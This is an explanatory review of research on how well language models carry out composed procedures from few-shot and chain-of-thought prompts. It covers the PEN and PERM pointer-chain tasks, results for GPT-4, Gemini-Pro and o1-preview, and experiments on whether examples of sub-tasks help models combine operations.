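# Few-shot chain-of-thought prompting for composed procedures: how reliable it is and where it fails

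## What is a composed procedure, and how is one taught in a prompt?

A composed procedure is a chain of simple operations in which each operation uses the results of earlier ones. Long multiplication, for example, uses only single-digit products, additions and carries, yet a person who knows the times table can still get it wrong by forgetting a carry. Similarly, a language model may perform each operation correctly on its own and still fail when it has to chain them together.

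A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and predicts which token, usually a word or part of a word, is likely to come next. Developers fit the model's weights, which are billions of numbers, to a very large body of writing. A user then supplies some text, called the prompt, and the model continues it one token at a time. In-context learning is when the model picks up a task from the prompt, with no change to its weights.

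Few-shot prompting puts a small number of solved examples in the prompt before the question. It became a standard method in 2020, when Brown, Mann and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-3, typically with 10 to 100 examples per prompt, in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. They called a prompt with an instruction and no examples "zero-shot", and a prompt with a single example "one-shot". They left open whether a model that succeeds has learned the task from the prompt or only recognised it from training. That question matters for composed procedures because a model may have met two operations separately in training but never chained together.

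A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps a model writes before its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced chain-of-thought prompting by adding such steps to the examples in few-shot prompts. In one example, a man has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three. An ordinary few-shot prompt gives only the answer, 11, while the chain-of-thought prompt first works out that two cans hold 6 balls and that 5 + 6 = 11. Eight examples of this kind more than doubled the scores of the largest models tested on a set of school word problems. Having the model write a row of dots instead of the steps, or write the steps after the answer, did no better than ordinary few-shot prompting. So the gain seems to depend on writing out the steps before the answer.

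A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought without needing examples of one. Developers usually train such a model with reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes the kinds of attempts that succeed more likely.

### A toy example

One example of a composed procedure is to reverse a word and then replace each letter with the next one in the alphabet. Reversing "cab" gives "bac", and replacing its letters gives "cbd". The replacement step is a simple cipher with a shift of one place, which *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) illustrates by turning "How are you?" into "Ipx bsf zpv?".

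Reversal and replacement are the primitive operations here, meaning the smallest operations the procedure uses. Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, draw such a procedure as a graph. Every node holds a value, and arrows run into it from the values that went into computing it. The toy example gives a graph with no branches:

cab → (reverse) → bac → (next letter) → cbd

Their own illustration, 7 × 49, does branch. Multiplying 7 by 9 gives 63, which splits into a final digit 3 and a carry of 6. Multiplying 7 by 4 gives 28, adding the carry gives 34, and joining 34 to the 3 gives 343. The solver has to keep the carry available while working out the other product. Researchers use the term "state tracking" for keeping such values correct from step to step. The graph's depth and width measure the problem's difficulty. Depth is the length of the longest path from input to output,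 and width is roughly the number of values a solver must hold at once. A chain of thought for the problem is the graph written out as text, with each value appearing after the values it depends on.

The graph can be divided into operations more or less finely. Treating the replacement of each letter in "bac" as a separate operation would give the toy example more steps without making it harder. Thomm, Camposampiero and colleagues (2024), in *Limits of Transformer Language Models on Learning to Compose Algorithms*, therefore work with sub-tasks, smaller tasks that exercise one or more of the primitives. The set of sub-tasks must make it possible to observe every primitive separately. "Reverse this word" and "replace each letter by the next" are sub-tasks of the toy procedure, and the whole procedure is their composition. Thomm and colleagues built two harder compositions, PEN and PERM, in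 which a solver moves between matching words.

An operation that is easy for a person can be hard for a model. Given 100 examples of words spelled backwards, GPT-3 restored the original word in 0.44% of cases. Brown and colleagues suggested tokens as a likely reason, because a model that receives most of a word as one unit has to split that unit before it can rearrange the letters. Later work suggests that tokens are only part of the reason. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) compared two experimental, non-frontier models, one of which received spelling information directly. Both scored 0% on 100 reversals, and typically wrote the word forwards. Models tested on *CharBench* (2025), a set of letter-level tasks, averaged 50.3% accuracy.

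Letter replacement has gone much better. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested it on GPT-5, Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and two Gemini 2.5 models without outside tools. Accuracy was nearly perfect on short strings but collapsed on long ones.

### Four kinds of prompt

There are several ways to teach the toy procedure without changing the model's weights. Each prompt in the table is followed by the question "sun", and the right answer is "ovt".

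| Kind of prompt | What stands before the question |
|---|---|
| Description only | Reverse the word, then replace each letter by the next one in the alphabet. |
| Input-output examples of the whole | cab → cbd; dog → hpe |
| Worked examples of the whole | cab: reversed, this is bac; with each letter moved on by one, it is cbd. The answer is cbd. |
| Examples of the parts only | Reverse: cab → bac. Next letter: dog → eph. |

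A description leaves the least to guess, but it usually leaves something. The one in the table, for example, doesn't specify what follows "z". Hou and colleagues specify it by treating the alphabet as a circle, so "z" becomes "a".

Input-output examples leave the procedure far more ambiguous. The pair "cab → cbd" fits both the intended procedure and a different rule: keep the first letter, move the second on by one place and the third by two. Another example, such as "dog → hpe", is needed to rule out the second rule. *MatheMagic* (O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of this ambiguity using arithmetic problems with secretly altered rules. It scored answers first against the intended rule alone, then against any rule consistent with the examples. With one example in the prompt, the more generous scoring raised GPT-5's accuracy by as much as 59 points. With 16 or more,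 it made almost no difference. A low score with only one or two input-output examples may therefore be due more to an ambiguous prompt than to a weakness in the model.

Worked examples show the intermediate state, "bac", and so show how to get from the input to the answer. *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Schärli and colleagues, 2022) tested the effect of showing steps on a task similar to the toy one, in which the model takes the last letter of each word in a list and joins them, so that "think, machine" gives "ke". The prompts contained the same two solved lists, with or without the steps. On new lists of four words, a version of GPT-3 scored 0% without the steps and 84.2% with them. Writing out steps still mattered for much stronger models three years later. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) had models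 look up numbers and keep a running total. DeepSeek-V3 could not get through four steps when it had to answer directly, while DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model built on it, got through more than 100.

When a prompt gives examples of the parts alone, something else in it has to signal that the question calls for both operations. In *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) use invented symbols for this. An asterisk in front of two words means "give the opposites", and a hash sign after them means "swap them", so "* Rich Humble #" should yield "Proud Poor". They vary the number of examples of each part from 2 to 30, and the number of examples of the whole from 0 to 10. Without examples of the whole, the two symbols are the only clue that the operations should be combined.

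In practice the kinds mix, and many experiments use a description followed by worked examples.

### Inferring, ordering and executing

A model that gives the wrong answer for "sun" may have failed to infer from the prompt which operations the procedure involves, or it may have put them in the wrong order. It may also have had the right plan but made a mistake in carrying it out, such as dropping a letter.

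The toy example doesn't reveal whether the steps were done in the wrong order, since replacing the letters first and reversing afterwards also gives "cbd". If the replacement applies only to the first letter, the order matters, because reversing first turns "cab" into "cac" and reversing last turns it into "bad".

The four prompts require these abilities to different degrees. With a full description, the model mainly has to execute the procedure. With input-output examples, it needs all three abilities. Worked examples show the operations in order, but the model must still work out what carries over to a new word. Examples of the parts show the operations but not their order.

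Comparing prompts on the same problems can therefore show whether a model failed to infer the rule or to execute it, which a wrong answer alone can't show. O'Brien and colleagues posed their altered arithmetic with and without a statement of the rule. One alteration is itself a composed procedure: reverse the digits of the numbers, do the sum, and reverse the digits of the result, so that 123 + 10 comes to 223. With 512 examples in the prompt, Qwen2.5 72B, an open model from 2024, solved 24.9% of these problems when it had to find the rule and 85.3% when the prompt stated it, so its difficulty was in inferring the rule. On problems that required writing the result in another number base, it solved 36.0% without the rule and 43.6% with it, so execution was the larger obstacle. GPT-5 largely closed the gap between inferring and executing. Averaged over nine alterations, it scored 87.7% from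 512 examples without the rule and 83.7% from the rule without examples.

Ordering is harder to isolate. Sinha and colleagues include it in planning, which they define as deciding what steps to take and in what sequence. They remove planning from their experiment by supplying the sequence. The best evidence on ordering comes from planning tests, in which a solver is given the permitted actions and must find a sequence that reaches a goal. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, set 360 newly created tasks of this kind. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, and the best specialised planning program solved 234. In their comparison across model generations, GPT-3.5 solved none. Because such tasks state the available actions, the result does not show that a model can infer an order from a handful of examples. It does make ordering a less likely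 cause when a frontier model fails on a short procedure that the prompt describes in full.

A model can fail at execution even when it has nothing to infer or arrange. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) tested frontier models on copying strings of zeros and ones, from about 130 digits to about 4,000. Every model's accuracy fell as the strings grew longer.

Task accuracy and step accuracy help distinguish these failures. Task accuracy is the share of problems whose final answer is correct. Step accuracy is the share of steps carried out correctly, given the state the model had reached. Suppose a model reverses "cab" into "bca" and then correctly replaces each letter with the next one in the alphabet, giving "cdb". Only the replacement is correct, so step accuracy is one half and task accuracy is zero. In a long procedure, even a low rate of step errors can make nearly every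 final answer wrong.

Task accuracy can also overstate how well a model follows a procedure. "Kayak" reads the same in both directions, so a model that skips the reversal still produces the correct "lbzbl". When Wei and colleagues read 50 correct answers from one model, they found that two were right by coincidence. A test's design can make such coincidences far more common. In MatheMagic, ordinary arithmetic gives the right answer to about 20% of the altered problems.

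### Why the test tasks are artificial

Tasks like turning "cab" into "cbd" have no practical use, but researchers use them partly because each problem has only one right answer, which a program can check. A translation or a summary has many acceptable versions.

The other reason is that a model trained on much of the web may have seen a published test with its answers and memorised them. Brown and colleagues tried to remove such overlaps from GPT-3's training data, but a bug left some in place. In a quarter of their benchmarks, a deliberately strict check flagged more than half of the material as possibly contaminated, though removing the flagged items barely changed most scores. Generating new problems at random with a program largely avoids this issue, and lets researchers make the problems longer or harder.

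This guards against memorised answers, but not against earlier practice on the same kind of problem. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) offers more than 100 problem generators with automatic checkers, in areas including arithmetic, logic and games, and is intended for both training and testing reasoning models. A reasoning model may therefore be tested on a new problem of a kind it has trained on extensively, and its success would then reveal little about what it learned from the prompt.

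Artificial tasks also leave out much of what makes everyday procedures difficult. Choosing a flight, for example, means weighing prices against departure times and reviews, and no step has a single correct result. Thomm and colleagues acknowledge that their set of tasks is limited and that more natural tasks would strengthen their conclusions.

Small details in how a problem is written can matter as much as the procedure. In one MatheMagic alteration, familiar signs take on new meanings, so a plus sign might stand for multiplication. With eight examples in the prompt, Qwen2.5 72B solved about 29% of these problems. It solved 96.4% when arbitrary capital letters stood for the operations instead. The operations were equally easy in both versions, but the old meanings of the signs made the first version harder for the model.

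## How well did prompted models carry out composed algorithms?

In 2024, Thomm and colleagues ran the most detailed prompting experiments on this question. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini-Pro on two invented word-matching tasks, PEN and PERM, using increasingly helpful prompts. On PEN, both models scored 0% with every prompt, except when GPT-4 could write and run code. On PERM, GPT-4 reached 42% and Gemini-Pro 9%, but only when the examples spelled out an algorithm the researchers designed by hand.

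Thomm, Terzic and colleagues wanted to know whether a model that already has the necessary operations can learn to chain them from a handful of examples. An earlier version of their paper, *Limits of Transformer Language Models on Learning Algorithmic Compositions* (2024), suggests that an ideal learner would need about 1 to 10 examples for a composition this small.

### PEN: follow a chain, report the neighbours

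PEN is short for "Pointer Execution's neighbor". A pointer is a value that gives the place to look next, and in PEN the last two characters of a word point to another word that begins with them. A small instance is the list

ab xy fq2mn cd5ef ab4fq wv7ql

The solver starts at the leftmost word, "ab", and outputs the word to its right, "xy". It then looks for another word beginning with "ab" and finds "ab4fq", whose right-hand neighbour is "wv7ql". Since "ab4fq" ends in "fq", the next word is "fq2mn", and its neighbour is "cd5ef". No word begins with "mn", so the procedure stops. The answer is "xy wv7ql cd5ef".

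The chain runs through "ab", "ab4fq" and "fq2mn", but none of these words appears in the answer. A model that writes only the answer must therefore find its place in the chain again each time. From "wv7ql" it must step left to "ab4fq", match that to "fq2mn", and step right to "cd5ef". Thomm and colleagues call these primitive operations left, match and right. A solver that takes notes doesn't need the left operation, because it can write down which chain word it has reached.

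The real problems are harder because the neighbours match one another too. The paper illustrates this with a longer list:

ab xy nb3ac xy2wv fq0zz xy5wv ab4fq wv7ql rt8gt ry4up ac3rt wv5ql

The correct answer is "xy wv7ql xy5wv". A solver that mistakenly tries to match from "xy", which is only a neighbour, will find two candidates, "xy2wv" and "xy5wv". "xy5wv" belongs later in the answer, while "xy2wv" is a near copy of it placed next to a word that is not on the chain. Thomm and colleagues call these false matches "attention traps", after the mechanism a language model uses to look up earlier parts of its text. Each neighbour except the last has two. The leftover words also form their own chain (here "nb3ac", "ac3rt", "rt8gt"), so a solver can't find the right words just by checking which ones link up.

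The test problems were also much longer than these illustrations. The first solved example in the printed prompt has 62 words, and the answers to the eight examples are 11 to 16 words long.

### PERM: follow a chain, count, and report it backwards

PERM (Pointer Execution Reverse Multicount) uses the same matching rule but has no neighbours and no traps. The solver follows the chain to its end and outputs the chain itself in reverse order. Each word carries a number, the count of matches made up to that word multiplied by the number of those matches that went left in the list.

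One solved example in the paper has a list of 20 words and starts at the fifth word, "sr0mw". That word leads to "mw0oq" in eighth place, a move to the right. "mw0oq" leads to "oq0zt" in seventh place, a move to the left. No word in the list begins with "zt", so the chain ends.

| Word | Matches so far | Leftward matches so far | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| sr0mw | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| mw0oq | 1 | 0 | 0 |
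| oq0zt | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Reversing the order gives the answer "oq0zt.2 mw0oq.0 sr0mw.0". Other problems were longer, such as the next example in the same prompt, which has a chain of 13 words. Its last word has the number 60, from 12 matches of which 5 went left. PERM requires more state tracking than PEN because the solver has to maintain two counters while it follows the chain and cannot write the first word of its answer until it reaches the end.

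### What happened on PEN

Besides task accuracy, Thomm and colleagues report two partial scores. Match accuracy, their form of step accuracy, is the share of steps in the answer that follow correctly from the word before. Termination accuracy is the share of answers that stop where no further match exists. All figures below are percentages.

| Prompt for PEN | GPT-4 task | GPT-4 match | GPT-4 termination | Gemini-Pro task | Gemini-Pro match | Gemini-Pro termination |
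|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight input-output examples | 0 | 4 | 12 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| The same, with a description | 0 | 4 | 11 | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| The same, with a request for steps | 0 | 14 | 8 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Analogical prompt | 0 | 16 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Description and step-by-step examples | 0 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 12 | 19 |
| Description and examples split into phases | 0 | 14 | 20 | 0 | 33 | 14 |

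With input-output examples alone, the match accuracies of 4% and 3% are close to chance. A random pick from a list of 60 words would be the right next word about 2% of the time.

The researchers then put a description of the procedure before the examples, covering where to start, which characters to match and when to stop, with repeated warnings that the "current word" is not the neighbour. This barely changed the scores. Adding the instruction to reason step by step raised GPT-4's match accuracy to 14%, while Gemini-Pro's fell to 1%.

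In analogical prompting, the model has to recall and solve three related problems before solving the one in the prompt. GPT-4 got 16% of its matches right this way and Gemini-Pro got none. One weakness of this prompt is that its description mentions only "the neighbor" of a word, without saying which side it is on. The solved examples in the other prompts make clear that it is the right-hand neighbor, but the analogical prompt has no solved examples, so a model has to work this out from the fact that the leftmost word has a neighbor on only one side.

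The step-by-step examples leave the model much less to work out, because for every move they state the two characters to look for, the word that begins with them, and that word's right neighbour. According to the earlier version of the paper, GPT-4 had itself used this format when asked for steps. With these examples, GPT-4's match accuracy rose to 23%, its best on the standard task without code, but it still solved no problems.

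In the examples split into phases, the solver first writes out the whole chain and then looks up the neighbours. Thomm and colleagues hoped this would make a model less likely to match from a neighbour by mistake. It seems to have worked for Gemini-Pro, whose match accuracy rose to 33%, but GPT-4 did worse than with the step-by-step format.

These match accuracies are all far too low for an answer of 11 or more words. Without code, GPT-4's best match accuracy on any variant of PEN was 39%. At that rate, if errors were independent, it would make ten correct matches in a row less than once in 10,000 attempts.

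The two models also failed in somewhat different ways. GPT-4's wrong answers nearly always used words from the list, and invented words made up 0 to 5% of its output across the two tasks. For Gemini-Pro, that share reached 40%.

### What happened on PERM

| Prompt for PERM | GPT-4 task | GPT-4 match | GPT-4 termination | Gemini-Pro task | Gemini-Pro match | Gemini-Pro termination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
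| Eight input-output examples | 6 | 37 | 12 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| The same, with a description | 0 | 45 | 14 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| The same, with a request for steps | 8 | 74 | 38 | 2 | 12 | 28 |
| Analogical prompt | 2 | 41 | 16 | 0 | 6 | 16 |
| Description and step-by-step examples | 14 | 96 | 80 | 0 | 82 | 6 |
| Description and examples split into phases | 42 | 95 | 62 | 9 | 77 | 19 |

GPT-4's match accuracy climbed from 37% to 96% as the prompts became more explicit, while its task accuracy stayed at 14% or below until the last prompt. So with step-by-step examples, GPT-4 could follow the chain quite well. Its main difficulty was counting. It judged whether each match went left or right without working it out, often incorrectly.

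The phased examples avoid that difficulty by first numbering every word in the list, so that the direction of a match follows from comparing two numbers. If "ar0pk" is 11th and "pk0tq" is 3rd, the match went left. After the chain is complete, the examples work out each multiplication on its own line. With this prompt, GPT-4's task accuracy tripled to 42%, but its match accuracy did not improve.

Thomm and colleagues do not count the 42% as evidence of composition, because GPT-4 was carrying out an algorithm that someone else had composed. That seems right. GPT-4 also executed the algorithm poorly, getting more than half of the problems wrong even though the prompt contained the complete method and eight demonstrations of it.

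The low scores at the top of the table are harder to interpret. PERM chains vary a good deal in length, and some of the 6% that GPT-4 solved from examples alone may have been very short. The drop to 0% after adding a description could easily be noise.

### Letting GPT-4 write a program

Both tasks are easy to program, so Thomm and colleagues also gave GPT-4 a code interpreter, which ran its code and returned the output, over several rounds if necessary. The prompt contained a description, one solved example and a request to reason step by step before using the interpreter. Task accuracy was 19% on PEN and 13% on PERM. On PEN this was the only setting in which GPT-4 solved anything, but on PERM it did much worse than with the phased examples. The researchers did not test Gemini-Pro this way.

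The researchers then read 20 randomly chosen responses. In all of them, GPT-4 had written code that ran and had copied the list of words correctly. Two responses gave the right answer and 13 gave a wrong one. In the other five, GPT-4 made ten attempts without settling on an answer, and the system cut it off.

In about a third of the 20 cases, GPT-4's first program went into an infinite loop. Thomm and colleagues do not explain why, but the start word is a plausible cause. It has only two letters, such as "bc", so it begins with its own last two characters. A program that searches from the left for a word beginning with "bc" will find the start word again and loop forever unless the code excludes it. This case is not covered in the description. GPT-4 usually detected a problem, but only one of the looping programs eventually led to a correct answer.

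GPT-4 also never tested its program on the solved example in the prompt. A human programmer would probably have done that first, and comparing the output with the known answer would have caught many of the errors.

### Ruling out simpler explanations

Raising the number of examples from eight to 32 did not improve task accuracy for GPT-4 or Gemini-Pro. For both models, it stayed at 0% on PEN and fell to 0% on PERM. Partial scores mostly rose. GPT-4's match accuracy on PERM went from 37% to 59%, and Gemini-Pro's on PEN went from 3% to 20%. The 32 examples were bare input-output pairs, and they were the most the researchers could use, because 64 would not fit into the 8,000-token limit of their version of GPT-4.

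Tokenization may also have contributed to the errors. If the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, split "ab4fq" in the wrong place, a model would have trouble matching "fq" to the start of "fq2mn". Thomm and colleagues checked this with GPT-4's tokenizer, which OpenAI has published. The digit always separated the two halves of a word, but 13.2% of the letter pairs, such as "bq", came out as two tokens instead of one. When they removed those pairs from the problems, accuracy on PEN fell from 19% to 5% instead of improving.

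This control gives little evidence about whether split letter pairs hurt GPT-4 when it did the matching itself, because the researchers ran it with the code interpreter. In that setup a program does the matching, and GPT-4 only has to copy the list into it, which it did correctly in every answer they inspected. The choice is understandable, since every other prompt scored 0% on PEN and left no room for a decline. The researchers could not find an open tokenizer to examine for Gemini-Pro.

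A further variant, Natural-PEN, replaced the letter pairs with English words, drawn from the 707 three-letter Scrabble words that GPT-4's tokenizer treats as a single token. With step-by-step examples, GPT-4 got 27% of the matches right, compared with 23% on the original task, and again solved no problems. With the code interpreter, it solved 5%. Unfamiliar letter strings are therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the failures. This experiment is also better evidence than the first that tokenization is not the cause.

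Finally, the researchers reduced the number of traps. GPT-4's match accuracy on PEN with step-by-step examples then rose from 23% to 39% (the figure in the paper's table; its text says 41%), but task accuracy remained at 0%. They take the rise as a sign that irrelevant matches easily mislead GPT-4, even when it writes out its steps.

Their other results give this reading less support. After the same change, Gemini-Pro's match accuracy fell from 12% to 8%, and GPT-4's match accuracy on Natural-PEN barely changed, from 27% to 29%. The change removed the planted near copies, so each neighbour matched one other word instead of two, but it still left some false matches. In the printed example of this version, the neighbour "gu" still leads to "gu3fl", another neighbour further along. No condition in the paper tests PEN with neighbours that match nothing.

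### o1-preview

Thomm and colleagues added a smaller set of tests on o1-preview, an early reasoning model that OpenAI released shortly before the final version of the paper.

| Prompt for o1-preview | PEN task | PEN match | PERM task | PERM match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight input-output examples | 0 | 5 | 10 | 22 |
| The same, with a description and a request for steps | 70 | 86 | 71 | 94 |
| Description and examples split into phases | 85 | 100 | 90 | 90 |

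GPT-4 scored 0% on PEN and 8% on PERM when given a description and a request for steps. With the same kind of prompt, o1-preview scored about 70% on both. Adding the phased examples raised o1-preview's scores by another 15 to 19 points and cut its average time from 77 to 41 seconds on PEN and from 64 to 47 on PERM. It seems that o1-preview could find a workable method from the description, but was faster and more reliable when given a good one in advance.

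Without the description, o1-preview did hardly better than GPT-4. It took an average of 83 seconds per PEN problem and solved none. The difficulty here was clearly in inferring the rule, because o1-preview could usually carry out the rule when given the description.

Eight examples are enough to determine the rule, at least for a solver that knows which operations to consider. The researchers wrote a small search program whose building blocks included left, match and right, and it found the PEN procedure from a single solved problem. A language model has a much harder search, because nothing in the input-output examples indicates that words have halves, that the halves match, or that position in the list matters.

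### GPT-4 on more familiar operations

PEN and PERM are unusual tasks, and GPT-4 might have done better with more familiar operations. *Benchmarking GPT-4 on Algorithmic Problems* (Petruzzellis, Testolin and Sperduti, 2024) tested it on three kinds of nested formulas. ListOps formulas combine single-digit numbers by taking their minimum, their maximum or the last digit of their sum. In [SM[SM86]1], for example, 8 + 6 = 14, which becomes 4, and 4 + 1 = 5. The arithmetic formulas use addition, subtraction and multiplication, and the algebra formulas require combining like terms such as 30xy and 33xy.

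The problems varied in depth of nesting and number of operands, each from two to four, giving nine levels of difficulty with 100 problems per level. The table shows GPT-4's average accuracy across all nine levels, in percent.

| Prompt | ListOps | Arithmetic | Algebra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 33 | 4 | 10 |
| Question, with "You are a brilliant mathematician" | 42 | 6 | 18 |
| Three input-output examples | 46 | 8 | 19 |
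| Worked examples in symbols | 48 | 14 | 24 |
| Worked examples in words | 58 | 29 | 25 |
| Request for steps, no examples | 71 | 49 | 39 |
| Request for steps, most common of five answers | 79 | 58 | 52 |

GPT-4 did better here than on PEN. Asking for steps without giving examples beat worked examples on all three kinds of formula, whereas worked examples did better on PERM. This is probably because GPT-4 had seen many formulas simplified in its training data and had its own method. The worked examples in this study are terse. The symbolic ones are just a chain of equalities, and a model that imitates them may write less working than it otherwise would. For PERM, GPT-4 had no existing method, and it improvised a poor way of counting.

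Better prompting helped mostly on the easier formulas, and the gains were generally smaller at the hardest levels, with three or four operands and deep nesting. Petruzzellis and colleagues conclude that the prompts made GPT-4 better at simple instances but did not give it a procedure that carried over to complex ones. The operations were familiar and the notation fixed their order, so GPT-4 had little to infer, and most of its errors on the harder formulas must have come from carrying out the steps.

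### A failure to compose, or to execute?

Thomm and colleagues conclude that in-context learning from a few examples "fails to compose knowledge from sub-tasks", but in their abstract they describe a failure to execute the sub-tasks. The results for GPT-4 and Gemini-Pro support the claim about execution much better.

The prompts with step-by-step examples state the rule and show every operation in order eight times, so the model has nothing left to compose. The researchers acknowledged in the earlier version that this experiment tests "reliable execution only". A score of 0% with such a prompt shows that GPT-4 could not carry out a rule it had been given. The 0% from bare examples therefore doesn't show whether GPT-4 inferred the rule, because a model that can't execute the rule will score 0% either way.

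A model fails to compose if it can do the parts of a procedure but not the whole. Thomm and colleagues assumed that GPT-4 and Gemini-Pro had learned the necessary operations in training and did not test those operations separately. They did test them in the small models they trained from scratch. PERM offers some indirect evidence about GPT-4. With step-by-step examples, it got 96% of its matches right on PERM but 23% on PEN, which uses the same matching rule. So GPT-4 could match words, but something about PEN made matching harder.

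The false matches are an obvious possible cause, but not the only one. The PEN lists in the printed prompts are also longer, with 44 to more than 60 words, compared with 13 to 20 in the PERM lists. PEN also requires the solver to alternate between finding a match and reading off its neighbour. Separating these causes would require running PEN on short lists, or with neighbours that match nothing, and the paper contains neither experiment.

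Research on newer models makes distraction a plausible cause. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) found that reasoning models wrote more and became less accurate when irrelevant material in the prompt more closely resembled the question. Longer distractors did not lead to longer output, which suggests that the models were treating similar material as useful information. PEN's traps are about as similar as distractors can be, since each differs from a correct word in a single digit.

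*CRiT-QA* (2026) is closer to PEN in design. Its questions require two, three or four linked facts, with a plausible false trail branching off at each link. Every model tested, including the most advanced, did worst on the four-link questions. But longer questions also contain more false trails, so this benchmark can't separate the effect of length from that of distraction either.

The best evidence for a failure to compose comes from o1-preview, which could execute PEN but could not discover the procedure from eight solved problems. This supports a narrower version of the conclusion, that a model may be able to follow a composed procedure without being able to infer it from inputs and outputs.

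The prompting experiments also cover only two tasks, both built on the same matching rule. Thomm and colleagues give no error bars, saying they were interested in broad trends. If each figure came from 100 problems, the 42% on PERM would have a margin of error of about ten points either way, and a true success rate of 3% could still produce a score of 0%. That uncertainty hardly matters for the contrast between GPT-4 and o1-preview, but it matters for small differences such as the one between Gemini-Pro's 9% and 0%.

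The models are also old. GPT-4 and Gemini-Pro date from 2023, and nobody appears to have published a rerun of PEN or PERM on anything newer than o1-preview. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (Dai and Fan, 2026) has the closest recent result, though it mainly studied how far models can count identical items. The median model lost count at 50. Three recent models also followed chains of pointers, with loads up to several times the number of items they could count. Dai and Fan attribute the difference to the chain of thought, where a model can write down its current place in a chain and find it again. This suggests that plain matching is no longer much of an obstacle for such models, but those pointer chains have none of PEN's neighbours or planted near copies.

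The prompts contained examples of the whole procedure, in varying detail, but no separate examples of copying, reversing or plain matching. The experiments therefore did not test whether GPT-4 or Gemini-Pro could build PEN from parts demonstrated in the prompt.

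## Do examples of the parts help a model perform the whole?

Examples of the parts haven't helped most of the models tested so far to perform the whole task. In experiments on twelve open models, accuracy on a two-step task rose when researchers added examples of the whole task to the prompt, and usually fell when they added examples of its parts. However, nine of those models date from 2023, and some newer models are better at combining operations defined separately in a prompt.

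### Prompts that show only the parts

*Do Large Language Models Have Compositional Ability?* (Xu, Shi and Liang, 2024) introduced the tasks that later experiments reuse. In one of them, an asterisk means "capitalise this word", so "* apple" gives "APPLE", and parentheses mean "swap these two words", so "( farm frog )" gives "frog farm". A question with both symbols, such as "( * bell * ford )", should give "FORD BELL". GPT-4 handled each operation correctly but failed when a question combined them, and Claude 3 failed in the same way.

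Xu and colleagues then measured the problem on open models, with ten examples per prompt. The table gives the results, in percent, for Llama 2 70B, which has 70 billion weights.

| Operations combined | Each part alone | Whole, from examples of the parts | Whole, from examples of the whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalise; swap | 100 and 100 | 37 | 100 |
| Capitalise; add two number words | 99 and 99 | 44 | 100 |
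| Swap; put into the past tense | 100 and 99 | 62 | 98 |
| Swap; give the opposites | 100 and 65 | 0 | 37 |
| Take a remainder; add two numbers plus one | 43 and 90 | 1 | 12 |
| Capitalise a word; add one to a number | 99 and 100 | 97 | 100 |
| Put a word into the past tense; add one to a number | 100 and 100 | 80 | 100 |

In the last two rows, the operations act on different pieces of the input, so "684 cat" becomes "685 CAT". Xu and colleagues call such tasks separable. In the other rows, one operation works on the result of the other, and the model did much worse. It could perform most of these compositions, since ten examples of the whole task raised its accuracy to 98% or more on five of the seven tasks.

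Larger models were not reliably better. On the task that combined capitalising and swapping, Llama 2 scored 7% at 7B, 1% at 13B and 37% at 70B. The original Llama scored 30% at 13B but 13% at 65B.

Some of the low scores may come from ambiguity, since the two symbols are the only clue that a question calls for both operations.

### Adding part examples to examples of the whole

Liu and colleagues reduced the ambiguity by putting examples of the parts and of the whole in the same prompt. They used nine composite tasks from Xu's collection and twelve open models: seven from the Llama and Llama 2 families, two from Mistral, Llama 3.3 70B, and two smaller models trained on the output of DeepSeek's reasoning model. A minimal prompt looks like this:

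| Input | Output | What the line shows |
|---|---|---|
| * Dry Lie | Wet Stand | Opposites |
| Sad Less # | Less Sad | Swap |
| * Eager Proud # | Humble Listless | Both |
| * Rich Humble # | (left for the model) | The question |

The right answer is "Proud Poor". Opposites are an awkward choice of operation because a word can have more than one. "Truth" is a valid opposite of "lie", for example, but it doesn't match the expected answer, "stand". This probably lowers scores on every task that uses opposites.

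The real prompts were longer. Liu and colleagues averaged results over four random orders of the examples, because a side experiment on two 7B models showed that the order changed accuracy drastically.

Accuracy on the whole task fell for most models as the number of examples of each part rose from 2 to 30. For Llama-13B, the average drop was 7.5%, which is modest, but one would expect 56 additional examples to help. Adding examples of the whole task did improve accuracy in nearly every setting.

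The average effect did not hold for every model and task. Llama 2 70B and the larger Mistral model already scored near the maximum on many tasks when the prompt had plenty of examples of the whole task, and adding examples of the parts barely affected them there. They too lost accuracy on harder tasks such as opposites and swap. More examples of the whole task also made models worse at questions about a single part.

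### Why the part examples get in the way

Many wrong answers were correct answers to only one of the parts. For "* Rich Humble #", a model might give the opposites, "Poor Proud", without swapping them. Liu and colleagues added more examples of opposites while keeping the numbers of swap examples and whole examples fixed. The share of answers that gave only the opposites rose, while the shares that gave only the swap or performed both operations fell. The models seem to have matched the question to one kind of example and imitated it, favoring kinds that appeared more often.

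Part examples seem to interfere mainly because they share a symbol with the question. When the researchers replaced the symbols in the whole examples and the question with unrelated ones, so that "( Eager Proud )" gave "Humble Listless", adding more part examples had little effect. When they kept the symbols but replaced the words and answers, so that "* Accept Low #" gave "ACCEPT LOW", adding more part examples still affected accuracy.

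Liu and colleagues also compared the output of Mistral-7B's attention mechanism on 100 simple and 100 composite questions. For opposites and swap, outputs were as similar between the two groups as within each group. For opposites and past tense, a combination with high accuracy, the groups were clearly different. This fits the idea that the model fails when it doesn't distinguish a composite question from a simple one. But it is a correlation in three layers of one model, and the wrong answers are better evidence for that idea.

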